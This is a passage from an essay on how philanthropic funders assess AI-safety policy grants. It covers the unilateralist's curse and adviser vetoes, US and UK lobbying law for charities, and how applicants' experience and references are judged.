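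None of this proves that the new laws reduce existential risk. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and it mostly requires companies to make disclosures. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh still found near-term policy for artificial general intelligence confusing, apart from two recommendations, and warned that some proposals that look great at first fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. The complaint that there was nothing concrete to ask for is therefore out of date, but some doubt remains, though less than before, about which requests are good.

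### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for caution does not depend on what anyone thinks of policy work. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England and released them in Australia, where their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value tends to decide whether it happens.

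Suppose that five funders, none of them selfish or biased, each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. The chance that all five refuse it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the project gets funded 67% of the time. With ten funders, this rises to 89%. In general, if N funders each independently make the mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

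Bostrom and colleagues also calculated how much higher each decision-maker's bar should be when others can act too. In their model, a person's estimate of a project is its true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people will think it positive. If projects' true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone decision-maker can act on any estimate above zero. When two people can each act alone, each should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. This is a mathematical case for a higher bar, and for raising it as more funders enter the field.

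The model applies to any project that could have negative value, including a useless study once its cost is counted, but mistakes in policy engagement can be worse. In a discussion of Linch Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, compared grantmaking to investing in start-ups, where one huge success pays for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a funder could pay for someone who is combative and unconvincing or who handles dangerous information badly.

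Austin answered with two sets of hypothetical results for 100 projects. If one project gains 1,000, four lose 100 each and the rest do nothing, a funder who backs them all gains 600 overall. If two gain 1,000 each and three lose 1,000 each, the same funder loses 1,000 overall, and careful screening becomes much more valuable. Austin believed the first set was closer to the truth. Nobody seems to have the data to show which is closer for policy engagement.

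The 67% figure also depends on the funders making their mistakes independently. In practice, they talk to each other and often consult the same experts. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of funding the harmful project would fall to 20%. Requiring a majority vote among five independent funders would cut it to about 6%, but would also make good projects that look strange less likely to be funded. If each funder has only a 40% chance of recognising such a project, its chance of being funded is 92% when any funder can act alone and 32% when a majority must agree.

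The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can stop a project, so that too many good projects are blocked. If five people can each block a good project, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one of them will block it 67% of the time. Hilton suspected something like this happened when funders asked several outside experts about a risky policy grant, although Habryka said the fund rarely consulted more than one or two.

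Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that where a group already leans too far against acting alone, their principle would make that bias worse. They note that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. If Moss was right that funders already overrate the dangers of policy work, raising the bar again because of the curse would be a mistake.

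An easier remedy is to find out why the others refused. Stein-Perlman recommends this in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), since other grantmakers may know something the newcomer does not. Their concerns sometimes turn out to be wrong, however. Zhang recalled an applicant whose history raised a few minor concerns. Another funder paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks, and as far as Zhang could later tell, none of the concerns came true.

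### What refusing costs

Funders can easily overlook the benefits they lose by refusing a project, because a refusal leaves no visible failure. Hilton thought that funders gave this loss too little weight, and an invented example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a policy project costs 1 and has a 20% chance of producing a gain of 10, for an expected net gain of 1 before counting any harm. If it goes wrong, it does 8 of harm. The grant is worth making if the chance of harm is 10% (2 − 1 − 0.8 = +0.2), but not if it is 15% (2 − 1 − 1.2 = −0.2). The break-even point is 12.5%, and few grantmakers could tell a 10% risk from a 15% one.

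Sometimes money can reduce the risk, and Hilton gave the example of hiring a good communications person. If spending another 0.1 on one brought the chance of harm down from 15% to 10%, the project would be worth +0.1 and the larger grant would be better than the smaller one. A funder who rejects a risky application, or cuts its budget to limit the damage, never finds out whether a larger grant would have been better.

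Waiting also has a downside, because governments pay attention to a subject for a while and then move on. Hilton gave COVID as an example of an opportunity that funders could miss. If a year spent gathering better evidence cut the chance of success from 20% to 15%, the grant would no longer be worth making even at the lower risk of harm, since 1.5 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.3. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cited timing as a reason for a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. The money pays for polling and communications to defend the UK's work on AI safety during what Founders Pledge considers a narrow political window. The think tank had already worked directly with senior officials for several years, so the decision was easier than it would have been with a new group.

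Considering Moss's question about who else the policymaker listens to can also reverse the answer. Suppose that without the grant an official would take advice from someone else, with an expected harm of 0.3, and that the grant would prevent this. Then making the grant is better than refusing it by 0.1, even in the version with a 15% chance of harm. The benefit is smaller if the official would listen to both advisers.

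Hilton's last concern was that if funders regularly paid people to study policy but seldom paid anyone to act on the results, ambitious people in the community would learn to propose studies. The field could then keep producing reports on accident reporting without anyone learning how to get a reporting rule passed. This would also keep the higher bar in place, because Bergal gave weight to previous policy experience and new people would have few ways to get it. It is hard to tell how far this happened, because Hilton was speculating and other funders were paying for policy work at the time. Habryka knew of at least $20 million in such grants, in addition to Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date, which had gone to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

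The estimate also shows why Bergal and Hilton could agree about the risks and still disagree about the grants. If the chance of success is 10% instead of 20%, the expected gain only covers the cost, and any chance of harm makes the project not worth funding. A grantmaker who doubts that the policies are good will therefore reject nearly every project, even without a special rule for policy engagement. A grantmaker who has already subtracted 0.8 for possible harm should not also demand a higher score because of that harm, since that would count it twice. A margin of safety may still be justified when other funders have considered the project and declined, because the funder who arrives at +0.2 may be the one who overestimated its value.

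## What does the law allow charitable money to do in politics?

A funder may refuse a policy engagement project because it thinks the project is risky, or because tax law complicates the grant. An applicant who gets no explanation cannot tell which, and may assume that the law forbids more than it does. Suppose the two researchers have finished their study of AI accident reporting, have joined a US charity that spends $2 million a year, and now want Congress to pass a reporting law. How far they can legally go in pushing for it depends mostly on who pays them and what exactly they ask for.

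### Elections

US law is strictest about elections. A 501(c)(3) charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, calls this ban absolute in *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. The ban covers public statements as well as money. A charity may still hold a forum on AI for all the candidates, or help people register to vote, provided it favours no candidate.

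A charity that breaks the rule can lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202535013* (2025) revoked one organisation's exemption because it had intervened in campaigns several times.

The IRS has been more lenient towards churches. In July 2025 it agreed to a settlement that would have let two Texas churches discuss candidates with their congregations during services. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026, ruling that the court had no power to approve the deal (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Loses Bid to Approve Deal Allowing Church Political Speech*, 2026). The Justice Department is now defending the settlement on appeal. According to Christianity Daily's *DOJ Defends IRS Agreement Limiting Johnson Amendment Enforcement for Churches*, the department relies on a doctrine that keeps civil courts out of religious matters, so a secular AI charity would probably gain nothing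 if the department won.

### How much a charity may lobby

Charities may lobby, which in US tax law means trying to influence specific legislation. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what they do, and the IRS has never said how much is substantial. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) cites a federal court decision from the 1950s that used a figure of 5% of an organisation's time and effort, but that is a weak basis for planning a budget. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its exemption and owe a tax of 5% of its lobbying spending. The IRS can charge its managers another 5% if they approved the spending knowing that the charity was likely to lose its exemption as a result.

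Congress had its own concerns about this test and added an alternative in 1976, as a Treasury explanation published by Tax Notes recounts. Under section 501(h), a charity can file a short form and have the IRS judge its lobbying by spending alone. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale, based on roughly everything the charity spends on its mission. For the researchers' charity it works as follows:

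| Part of the $2 million | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Fourth $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | 12.5% | $250,000 |

The charity could spend its full $250,000 lobbying limit on talking to legislators directly, but only a quarter of it, $62,500, on "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same grassroots limit in its June guide. If the charity spent $290,000 on lobbying, it would owe $10,000, a 25% tax on the extra $40,000. It would risk its tax exemption only if it lobbied too much over a four-year period.

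The lobbying allowance stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. The share of its budget that a charity can use for lobbying falls from 20% if it spends $500,000 a year to 2% if it spends $50 million. Two independent charities each spending $2 million a year may use $500,000 for lobbying between them, but a single charity spending $4 million may use only $350,000. The lobbying limits therefore don't explain why a funder might prefer large, established organisations for policy work.

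### What counts as lobbying

Much of what funders call policy engagement is not lobbying in this sense. The researchers could spend all year advising a federal agency on accident-reporting rules it already has the power to make, without using any of the $250,000. But they are lobbying once they ask a senator's staff to support a new law, even if the proposal is their own draft and nobody has introduced it as a bill yet.

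The law also makes exceptions for some communications about legislation, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) explains with dozens of examples. The most useful exception for a research group covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which can take a position if it gives readers enough facts on both sides to reach their own view. In one example, an organisation's study concludes that a pesticide is extremely harmful, calls for the Senate to pass a pending ban and names the undecided senators on the committee. This is not lobbying, but it would be if the study also told readers to write to those senators. A fact sheet that left out the contrary evidence would not qualify for the exception either.

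The researchers may therefore publish a fair study that recommends a reporting law and send it to every member of the relevant committee. They may also discuss AI accidents with legislators as a general problem, as long as they do not address the merits of a specific proposal.

Another exception covers technical advice, but only when a committee or other government body asks for it in writing and all its members can see the answer. A phone call from a senator's office is not enough, nor is a letter from the senator, who is only one member. If a committee's staff want the researchers' opinion of a draft bill, it is worth getting the request in writing from the committee.

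The order in which an organisation distributes a report can also affect how much of its spending counts as lobbying. In another example, an organisation spends $5,000 on a balanced report meant mainly for a lobbying campaign, then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. Both the $5,000 and the cost of the mailing count as lobbying. If the organisation had first sent the report to universities and newspapers, on the scale usual for such reports, only the costs of the letter, copying and mailing would have counted.

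Bergal's higher bar covered anyone who interacts with policymakers, so it applied to much more than lobbying. The legal definition of lobbying is also a poor guide to downside risk. An adviser can irritate an agency's staff for a year without lobbying, and a charity that asks its supporters to back a popular bill is lobbying even if it never meets an official.

### Why private foundations are more careful

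A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. It cannot use the 501(h) test. Under section 4945 of the U.S. Code, *Taxes on taxable expenditures*, it must pay tax on any money it spends trying to influence legislation, including grants it earmarks for lobbying. A grant is earmarked if the foundation and the recipient have agreed, orally or in writing, that the money will pay for lobbying. A foundation would therefore owe the tax if it gave the researchers' charity $60,000 to campaign for a reporting law. The law firm Adler & Colvin treats such spending as prohibited in its *Lobbying overview for private foundations*.

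But a foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* confirms that the foundation owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying, provided the foundation did not earmark it for that. In one of the regulation's examples, the charity tells the foundation in advance that it lobbies a state legislature, and the foundation still owes no tax on the grant.

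Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation can fund a project that includes lobbying without owing tax, as long as its grant is no larger than the part of the budget that does not pay for lobbying. If the researchers plan a $400,000 project that includes $60,000 of lobbying, a foundation may give up to $340,000. If it gave the full $400,000, it would owe tax on $60,000.

The foundation can rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt it. In the regulation's example, a charity budgets $50,000 a year for lobbying in a $100,000-a-year project, but spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The foundation pays $40,000 that year and owes no tax on it. It then pays another $40,000 knowing about the overspending, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying. Only $10,000 of the second year's spending is not lobbying, so the other $30,000 of the foundation's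 second payment is taxable.

The rule restricts what a foundation agrees to fund more than how its money is used. Each foundation counts only its own grants towards the limit, so two foundations could give $200,000 each and cover the researchers' whole budget, including lobbying, without either owing tax.

Some funders go further and forbid grantees to use any of the grant for lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) says that, contrary to popular belief, the law does not require foundations to do this, even for project grants. An IRS letter supports this for grants to public charities, which are broadly 501(c)(3) charities with wide public support. A foundation that bans lobbying with such a grant is stricter than the law requires.

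Tax law also doesn't require Coefficient's higher standard for general support. If anything, the law makes general support easier to give, because the foundation does not need to check a lobbying budget. Coefficient's stated reason is that general support is harder to assess, which may be a good reason but is unrelated to lobbying limits.

When the recipient is not a public charity, a foundation must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which Adler & Colvin's *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017) describes as a set of oversight procedures that begins before the grant. The grant agreement must also rule out lobbying. Foundations face separate restrictions on grants to individuals for travel or study. Funding an existing charity therefore involves less legal work for a foundation than funding a lone researcher or a start-up company. This is nearly the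 reverse of Bergal's higher bar for organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund was not a private foundation, but individuals and companies were also among the applicants who created the most legal work for its parent charity.

### Why money for 501(c)(4) groups is scarce

If the researchers wanted to campaign full time for their law, they could set up a 501(c)(4) group. These groups may lobby without limit and may take part in election campaigns, as long as election work is not their main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But their donors cannot deduct the gifts.

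Since January 2026, a donor in the top bracket has been able to save at most about 35 cents in federal income tax for each dollar given to charity, so a $100,000 gift to a charity can cost the donor as little as $65,000. A gift to a 501(c)(4) group brings no such saving, so the same $65,000 gives the group only $65,000. To be an equally good use of the donor's money, the group must achieve about 54% more with each dollar it receives. This is a reason to set a higher bar for grants to these groups, and unlike most of the other reasons, it can be quantified. Before 2026, the saving was up to 37 cents and the required advantage about 59%, so the new rule has narrowed the gap slightly.

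The number does not apply to donors who have already reached the legal limit on how much they can deduct in a year, because they lose no deduction by funding a 501(c)(4) group. The researchers may not need such a group, since their charity can do the same lobbying with deductible gifts as long as it stays within its $250,000 lobbying limit.

A bigger obstacle is that much philanthropic money can no longer pay for unlimited lobbying because donors have already put it into private foundations or donor-advised funds. A private foundation can support a 501(c)(4) group only for charitable work that does not include lobbying. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor, from which the donor recommends grants after taking the deduction. These funds can give general support to charities that lobby, but they cannot make grants to individuals. Their grants to 501(c)(4)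 groups must be for a charitable purpose and need extra oversight, and many sponsors prefer to avoid making them.

Donors keep more freedom if they hold their money in a limited liability company, an ordinary business that they can use for giving. They get no deduction when they put money in, but the company can later fund charities and 501(c)(4) groups or invest in start-ups, and the donors can still deduct the gifts to charities. Personal gifts offer the same flexibility. Donors can also spend their own money on elections, within the limits of election law, as Carrick Flynn's backers did in 2022.

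So where new donors put their AI fortunes will affect what the field can do for decades. If most of the money goes into foundations and donor-advised funds, research groups could have plenty while lobbying groups run short, even if every grantmaker thought lobbying was the better investment. For the same reason, a 501(c)(4) group that one funder has refused may do better with a donor who can give personal money, and an adviser such as Longview might know one.

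### England and Wales

Charity law in England and Wales sets no percentage limit on lobbying. The guidance from the regulator, the Charity Commission, *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (CC9), mainly concerns an organisation's purpose. An organisation with a political purpose, such as changing a particular law, cannot be a charity. But a charity with a wider purpose may campaign to change that law if this would help it achieve its purpose. For example, the Commission would refuse to register a group set up to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental charity that tried to change airport policy as one part of its work.

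By the same reasoning, a British institute founded only to win an AI accident-reporting law would probably not qualify as a charity, but one founded to protect the public from dangerous technology could campaign for that law. It could put all its resources into the campaign for a time, as a village preservation charity does in CC9's example to fight a large development. A US charity of the researchers' size could spend no more than $250,000 on such a campaign.

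CC9 defines politics more broadly, though. Political activity includes trying to change government policy or the decisions of public bodies, so asking a British ministry to adopt a reporting rule counts, although the equivalent request to a US agency would not count as lobbying. Asking a private AI company to report its accidents does not count in either country. British charities, like American ones, may not support parties or candidates. Those that want more freedom can work alongside a separate campaigning body that is not a charity.

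Trustees must also weigh the likely benefits of a campaign against its costs and risks. They have the same duty for every other decision, including whether to fund a study, so it is not a legal basis for holding policy work to a higher bar. The duty requires them to consider downside risk, but it is not evidence that policy work carries more of it.

CC9 has not changed since November 2022, but British charities may soon face more paperwork. In October 2026 the UK's Ethics and Integrity Commission proposed a public register of organisations that lobby the government, including charities, possibly with a fee, though small charities would pay little or nothing. Civil Society's *Lobbying register proposals could have 'chilling effect', charities warn* (2026) reports that NCVO, an umbrella body for charities, worried that small groups might stop campaigning. The work of registering could deter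 a group with no paid staff more than the fee would.

### Foreign money

Existential-risk funders often give across borders, so they also face rules on foreign influence. Foreigners without permanent residence in the US may not spend money on US elections, but they may give to US charities that lobby. Someone who lobbies in the US at a foreign funder's direction may have to register as a foreign agent, so a grant that lets the charity choose its own positions is safer than one that comes with instructions.

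The UK is tightening its rules. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, reviewed foreign financial influence on British politics for the government. *The Rycroft Review* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026) warns of persistent foreign interference but accepts that good ideas from overseas have benefited British democracy. The Representation of the People Bill would add tougher checks on political donations. The House of Lords was still considering it in late November 2026, and the government had by then proposed almost 300 amendments, according to *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026).

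Donation rules matter less to a charity that publishes research or briefs officials than to one that campaigns close to an election. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that a charity may have to register with the Electoral Commission if its material could suggest to the public that particular parties or candidates support its policies. Once registered, it can accept larger donations for that campaign only from permitted donors, who are mostly based in the UK. An American foundation could fund the British institute's study of accident reporting, but not a campaign of this kind.

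## How do funders judge an applicant who will deal with policymakers?

Even when the law permits a grant, a grantmaker has to judge whether the applicants will do more good than harm when dealing with officials. The two researchers now want $250,000 a year for two years to advise congressional staff and federal agencies on AI accident reporting. Coefficient Giving's AI governance call is the fullest published guide to what a funder might look for. It lists six criteria: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Coefficient Giving describes its assessment as holistic and assigns no weights to the criteria.

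Coefficient wrote the call mainly with research in mind. Most of its subject areas concerned "developing and vetting" policies, though it also covered training for people in government and work to improve cooperation between states. Applicants who plan to deal mainly with officials therefore have to work out for themselves how the general criteria apply to them. The call also excluded AI governance work with no major bearing on global catastrophic risks.

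### What would satisfy the six criteria

A theory of change explains how a project's activities are supposed to lead to its goal. Coefficient wants a plausible strategy for making an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and activities that follow from that strategy. For the researchers' plan to work, congressional staff would have to use the researchers' wording, Congress would have to pass a law, companies would have to report accidents honestly, and an agency would have to notice a dangerous pattern and then act in time. If each step had a 60% chance of happening once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 8%.

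A committee's written request for draft wording would support the first link, and a study of how accident reports changed aviation practice would support the last two. An annual conference would need a separate justification, because none of the five steps depends on one.

Coefficient judges track record by similar projects the applicants have managed, or by other signs of promise. The researchers' published study is only weak evidence that they can advise a committee. It would be stronger evidence if an agency had adopted their earlier advice, or if officials had come back with more questions. Coefficient also suggests that research applicants without much of a record name advisers who have relevant expertise. A retired committee lawyer who had agreed to read the researchers' drafts might partly make up for a limited record.

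Coefficient uses "strategic judgement" to mean making good decisions under uncertainty or time pressure, being open about one's reasoning and paying attention to the size of effects. This is hard to show on a form, but it may matter most in policy work, where opportunities come at short notice. For example, a committee might offer to adopt the reporting rule if the researchers endorse a bill that also cancels stricter state laws, and ask for an answer by evening. A grantmaker can assess applicants' judgement more easily if they have already written down which deals they would refuse and why.

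Coefficient accepts that projects carry risk, and asks applicants to identify only the main ways theirs could fail or do harm. The researchers might say they worry most that one party will adopt the issue as its own, so they will look for a sponsor from each party before publishing any wording. But Coefficient's first stage concentrates on theory of change, track record and judgement, so a careful plan for avoiding harm does little to help applicants with a thin record. Assessing these first suits research better than policy engagement, where possible harm is the main reason for a higher bar.

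Cost-effectiveness includes the burden a project puts on others, such as the time it takes from evaluators and collaborators. In policy work, this could reasonably include the hours that existing groups spend coordinating with a newcomer. Scale is mostly about whether the budget fits the size of grant the funder prefers. The researchers' new budget falls within Coefficient's preferred range for first grants, but the $150,000 budget for their original study did not.

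### What other funders add

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team had earlier made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, describes similar criteria in *Our grantmaking process*, with the same scale from −5 to +5 and a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. The fund also values what a grant can teach funders. Its team had paid for Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety partly to find out whether public communication worked, when other funders doubted it. A first grant for congressional briefings could be worth making for the same reason, if someone records what happened.

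The fund gives a niche policy proposal as an example of a long shot worth backing, one that governments might ignore completely or adopt with very large effects. This sounds friendlier to policy engagement than Bergal's much higher bar, but the fund also tries to screen out projects with a substantial chance of serious harm. It is particularly worried about "safety-washing", meaning work that makes dangerous AI look safe. The researchers could contribute to safety-washing if companies turned their rule into a voluntary scheme, reported very little, and cited the scheme as proof that no law was needed.

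Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists nine questions that its staff try to answer early in an investigation. Most overlap with Coefficient's criteria, but Longview explicitly asks what would happen without the grant, a comparison that Moss said funders almost never made. It also asks about the track record of similar work, as well as the strengths of the people. If nine out of ten attempts to create a new federal reporting duty had failed, even a very capable team should start from that figure and explain why its attempt would differ.

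Longview recommends a grant if at least two of its staff consider it exceptional. Its written report to donors includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions about its results. For the researchers, Longview might predict a 70% chance that a committee's staff ask for a second meeting within six months, a 20% chance that a member of Congress introduces their rule within two years, and a 4% chance that it becomes law.

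A single outcome can't show whether 20% was the right number. But if a funder made fifty separate predictions of 20%, about ten should come true, and a result of three or seventeen would suggest that its grantmakers misread politics. *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* quotes a post saying that Open Philanthropy was already making such forecasts by 2016 so that it could measure its accuracy later. Accurate predictions show that a grantmaker understands how events are likely to unfold, but not whether those events are good, since Congress could pass the reporting law as predicted without the law preventing anything.

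The Astralis Foundation supplies much of the theory of change in its 2026 call on middle powers. It argues that countries such as the UK, Japan and the Netherlands have influence over AI through their chip supply chains, capital, diplomacy and talent. Applicants mainly have to show how their project would help these countries recognise what is at stake, gain influence, use it to make AI safer, or help the US and China coordinate. The researchers' work with Congress would be a poor match, but a similar project with the Japanese government might fit well. Astralis aims to make final decisions within eight weeks, which is useful if a government's consultation closes in three months.

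### Experience and private references

Hilton had the impression that funders tried to manage the risks of policy work by looking for very senior people whom they already knew well, perhaps with 20 years' experience. In the discussion under weeatquince's post, Bergal thought 20 years was too high a bar, but agreed that policy experience had been important in her decisions and that she was much more likely to fund senior applicants. Hilton reported that people working in policy thought the choice of project and the plan for managing its risks mattered more than seniority. They also thought that senior people often brought political baggage, while junior people could work without attracting attention.

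Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on whom the project needs to reach. A former chief of staff to a Democratic senator could get the researchers meetings with the Democrats on a committee but make the Republicans suspicious. A grantmaker can foresee this from the person's public career, but it is harder to predict how a 25-year-old will behave when a senator's aide is rude to them. Some projects may do best with a junior team and two experienced advisers, one from each party. This would also be easier to arrange than persuading a senior official to give up a secure job for a two-year grant.

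Hazell (2026), drawing on two and a half years at Coefficient, lists judging people among a grantmaker's main skills in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Even when a theory of change looks sound, the grantmaker has to decide whether the team will make it work. *What's wrong with grantmaking* treats references, including how strongly former colleagues endorse an applicant, as part of the assessment. Judging people matters more when funders look for founders, as Coefficient now does, because the funder may supply the idea and so be assessing mainly the person.

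Many references are informal and private. Bergal said the LTFF had sometimes turned down projects, including policy projects, because someone had shared information or an impression that made the project look riskier or less useful. The fund did not tell applicants who had spoken or what they had said. Hilton had heard of applicants who learned only that an anonymous person had vetoed them.

Funders have good reason to keep references secret, because people speak less frankly if the applicant will find out. But applicants cannot correct a mistake they never hear about, and in a small field a grantmaker can hear the same story several times. Imagine that 20% of applicants would do a bad job, and that a referee speaks badly of 60% of those and 15% of the others. After one bad reference, the chance that the applicant would do a bad job is 50%. After two independent bad references, it is 80%,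 but if the second referee is only repeating the first, it is still 50%. Grantmakers therefore need to ask referees where their information comes from.

### Outside advisers and vetoes

Outside advisers can supply knowledge that a grantmaker lacks. Bergal gave more weight to advisers whose judgement she trusted. But she found that policy people disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good, so the choice of advisers made a big difference to the result.

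The LTFF generally funded a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and it set a high bar for another manager to block the grant. If each of four managers had an independent 30% chance of being excited by a sound but unusual project, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them was.

In policy and biosecurity, one outside expert could cancel this advantage. Experts had no formal veto, but Habryka said that if the expert the fund consulted was negative about such a project, the fund probably did not support it. On reflection, he also thought that the fund consulted more experts about policy grants than about others.

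If each adviser independently has a 25% chance of objecting to a sound project, and one objection is enough to reject it, 56% of sound projects pass two advisers and 24% pass five. Vetoes also stop harmful projects, as intended. The table uses an assumed 60% chance that each adviser objects to a harmful project.

| Rule | Sound projects approved | Harmful projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, who can veto | 75% | 40% |
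| Two advisers, either can veto | 56% | 16% |
| Five advisers, any can veto | 24% | 1% |
| Five advisers, two must object | 63% | 9% |
| Five advisers, three must object | 90% | 32% |

Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are harmful. Giving five advisers a veto instead of two would stop one or two more harmful projects but lose 29 more sound ones. This makes sense only if a harmful project does about 20 times as much damage as a sound one does good. Asking five advisers and refusing only when two object works better than giving two advisers a veto, since it approves more sound projects and fewer harmful ones. So a funder can consult more experts without giving each of them a veto.

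Consulting extra advisers takes time and, like extra funders, they help less if their judgements are not independent. Bergal found that policy advisers disagreed, which suggests that their judgements are at least partly independent. This makes a second opinion more valuable, but it also makes a rule of rejecting applicants over any objection more harmful.

An adviser's reasons may be more useful to a grantmaker than their verdict on the applicant. If an adviser says "The committee already has a better draft", the grantmaker can check the claim or put it to the researchers without saying where it came from. "I have a bad feeling about them" is much harder to use, although it is sometimes right.

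One commenter suggested that the LTFF ask its experts whether they would agree to be named. The Astralis Foundation publicly lists six advisers for its call, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several AI governance specialists. Applicants can use such a list to spot an adviser who works for a competitor, but not to find out what any adviser said about a particular applicant.

### Grantmakers' own policy experience

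A funder with experienced staff depends less on outsiders. The commenter who complained in 2022 about the LTFF's lack of policy experience also noted that neither of Open Philanthropy's two AI governance staff had worked in government or a policy organisation. A fund manager doubted that the lack of such experience mattered as much as it seemed. The manager had a background in forecasting but was no keener than colleagues on forecasting grants, and suggested that people with policy backgrounds might not favour policy grants either. That is plausible, since a former lobbyist may be quicker to see that a lobbying plan will fail. But people with policy experience might still choose better grants, even if they approved about the same number.

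In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy, which several of these funders had turned down, reviewed the public profiles of grantmakers at the five main AI safety funders. One grantmaker clearly had several years' experience of political advocacy, five were borderline, and ten had a little experience. The director counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five advocates, against 19 researchers. The director had an obvious stake in the result, and the ratio of almost four to one depends on the weights. Researchers would still outnumber advocates if the borderline cases counted in full and those with a little experience were left out (six advocates), or if only the clear case counted (one advocate).

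Some funders have since hired people from government. Open Philanthropy had advertised for a policy adviser with a strong record of driving change at the federal level, according to its job description. Shortly before the count, it hired Melanie Harris, who had spent more than seven years in the US government, including at the White House budget office and on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. She had also worked in government relations (Coefficient Giving's *Melanie Harris*). Ed Williams joined in May 2026 from the UK civil service, where he had worked on policy for AI data centres (Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*).

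Most of the other team members whose careers Coefficient describes came from research or from building the AI safety field. Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* describes the head of the team as a former research analyst who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Coefficient's *Trevor Levin* mentions a fellowship in AI governance and studies in law and government, and its *Nick Gabrieli* mentions undergraduate research. But Levin has worked on US policy grants since 2023 and has spent three years seeing which ones succeed, which is also a kind of policy experience.

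Longview Philanthropy also tried to recruit one to three people for US AI policy grantmaking in June 2026. Its advertisement, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, welcomed experience in government, congressional offices, campaigns or advocacy, although think-tank work or grantmaking could also qualify. The head of its US policy grants at the time had a research background, according to Longview's *Aidan O’Gara*. By November 2026 he was no longer on the staff list in Longview's *About*, which described only one of the ten people in the AI programme as focusing on US AI policy.

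Even a well-chosen team will be small. Hazell roughly estimated in March 2026 that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and said that grantmakers have broad responsibilities and must often defer to others. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the Center for AI Policy that he was not a Washington insider and had relied mainly on people who were. The centre's director complained that many such advisers were themselves new to Washington, and that a grantmaker could ignore their advice without consequence. Advice from an experienced colleague on the grantmaking team is harder to ignore than advice from outside.

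### Why policy success is hard to measure

Funders need references and advisers partly because it is hard to see which policy grants have worked. Laws take years to pass, and most attempts fail. If a good group has a 10% chance each year of winning a useful law and a weak group has a 2% chance, the good group has a 59% chance of winning none in five years and the weak group has a 90% chance. The weak group is only about one and a half times as likely to go five years without a law, so that record is a poor basis for closing either group.

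Success is also hard to interpret, because several groups usually share it. Suppose three groups helped pass a law worth 9 units. If the law needed all three, each can truthfully say that its work made a difference of 9, and a donor who added up their reports would count 27. If any two would have been enough, no group made a difference alone, although together they made all of it. Giving each group a third of the credit avoids counting the law three times, but it does not tell the donor which group to fund next.

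*Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that AI safety grants are often hard to judge. It also notes that the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws relied on philanthropic support. This is good reason to think donors helped, but it doesn't show how much each grant mattered or whether the moratorium would have failed anyway.

The LTFF's 2019 grant to Hilton was for a project supporting the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of UK members of parliament and peers. Hilton gave a much more precise figure, saying that the group seemed to achieve one policy change for every nine months and £35,000 spent. The cost of each change the group caused would be £70,000 if half of the changes would have happened without it, or £175,000 if it deserved only a fifth of the credit. Either might still be a bargain,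 depending on the change, since a new duty on ministers to prepare for pandemics and a sentence in an unread strategy document could each count as one.

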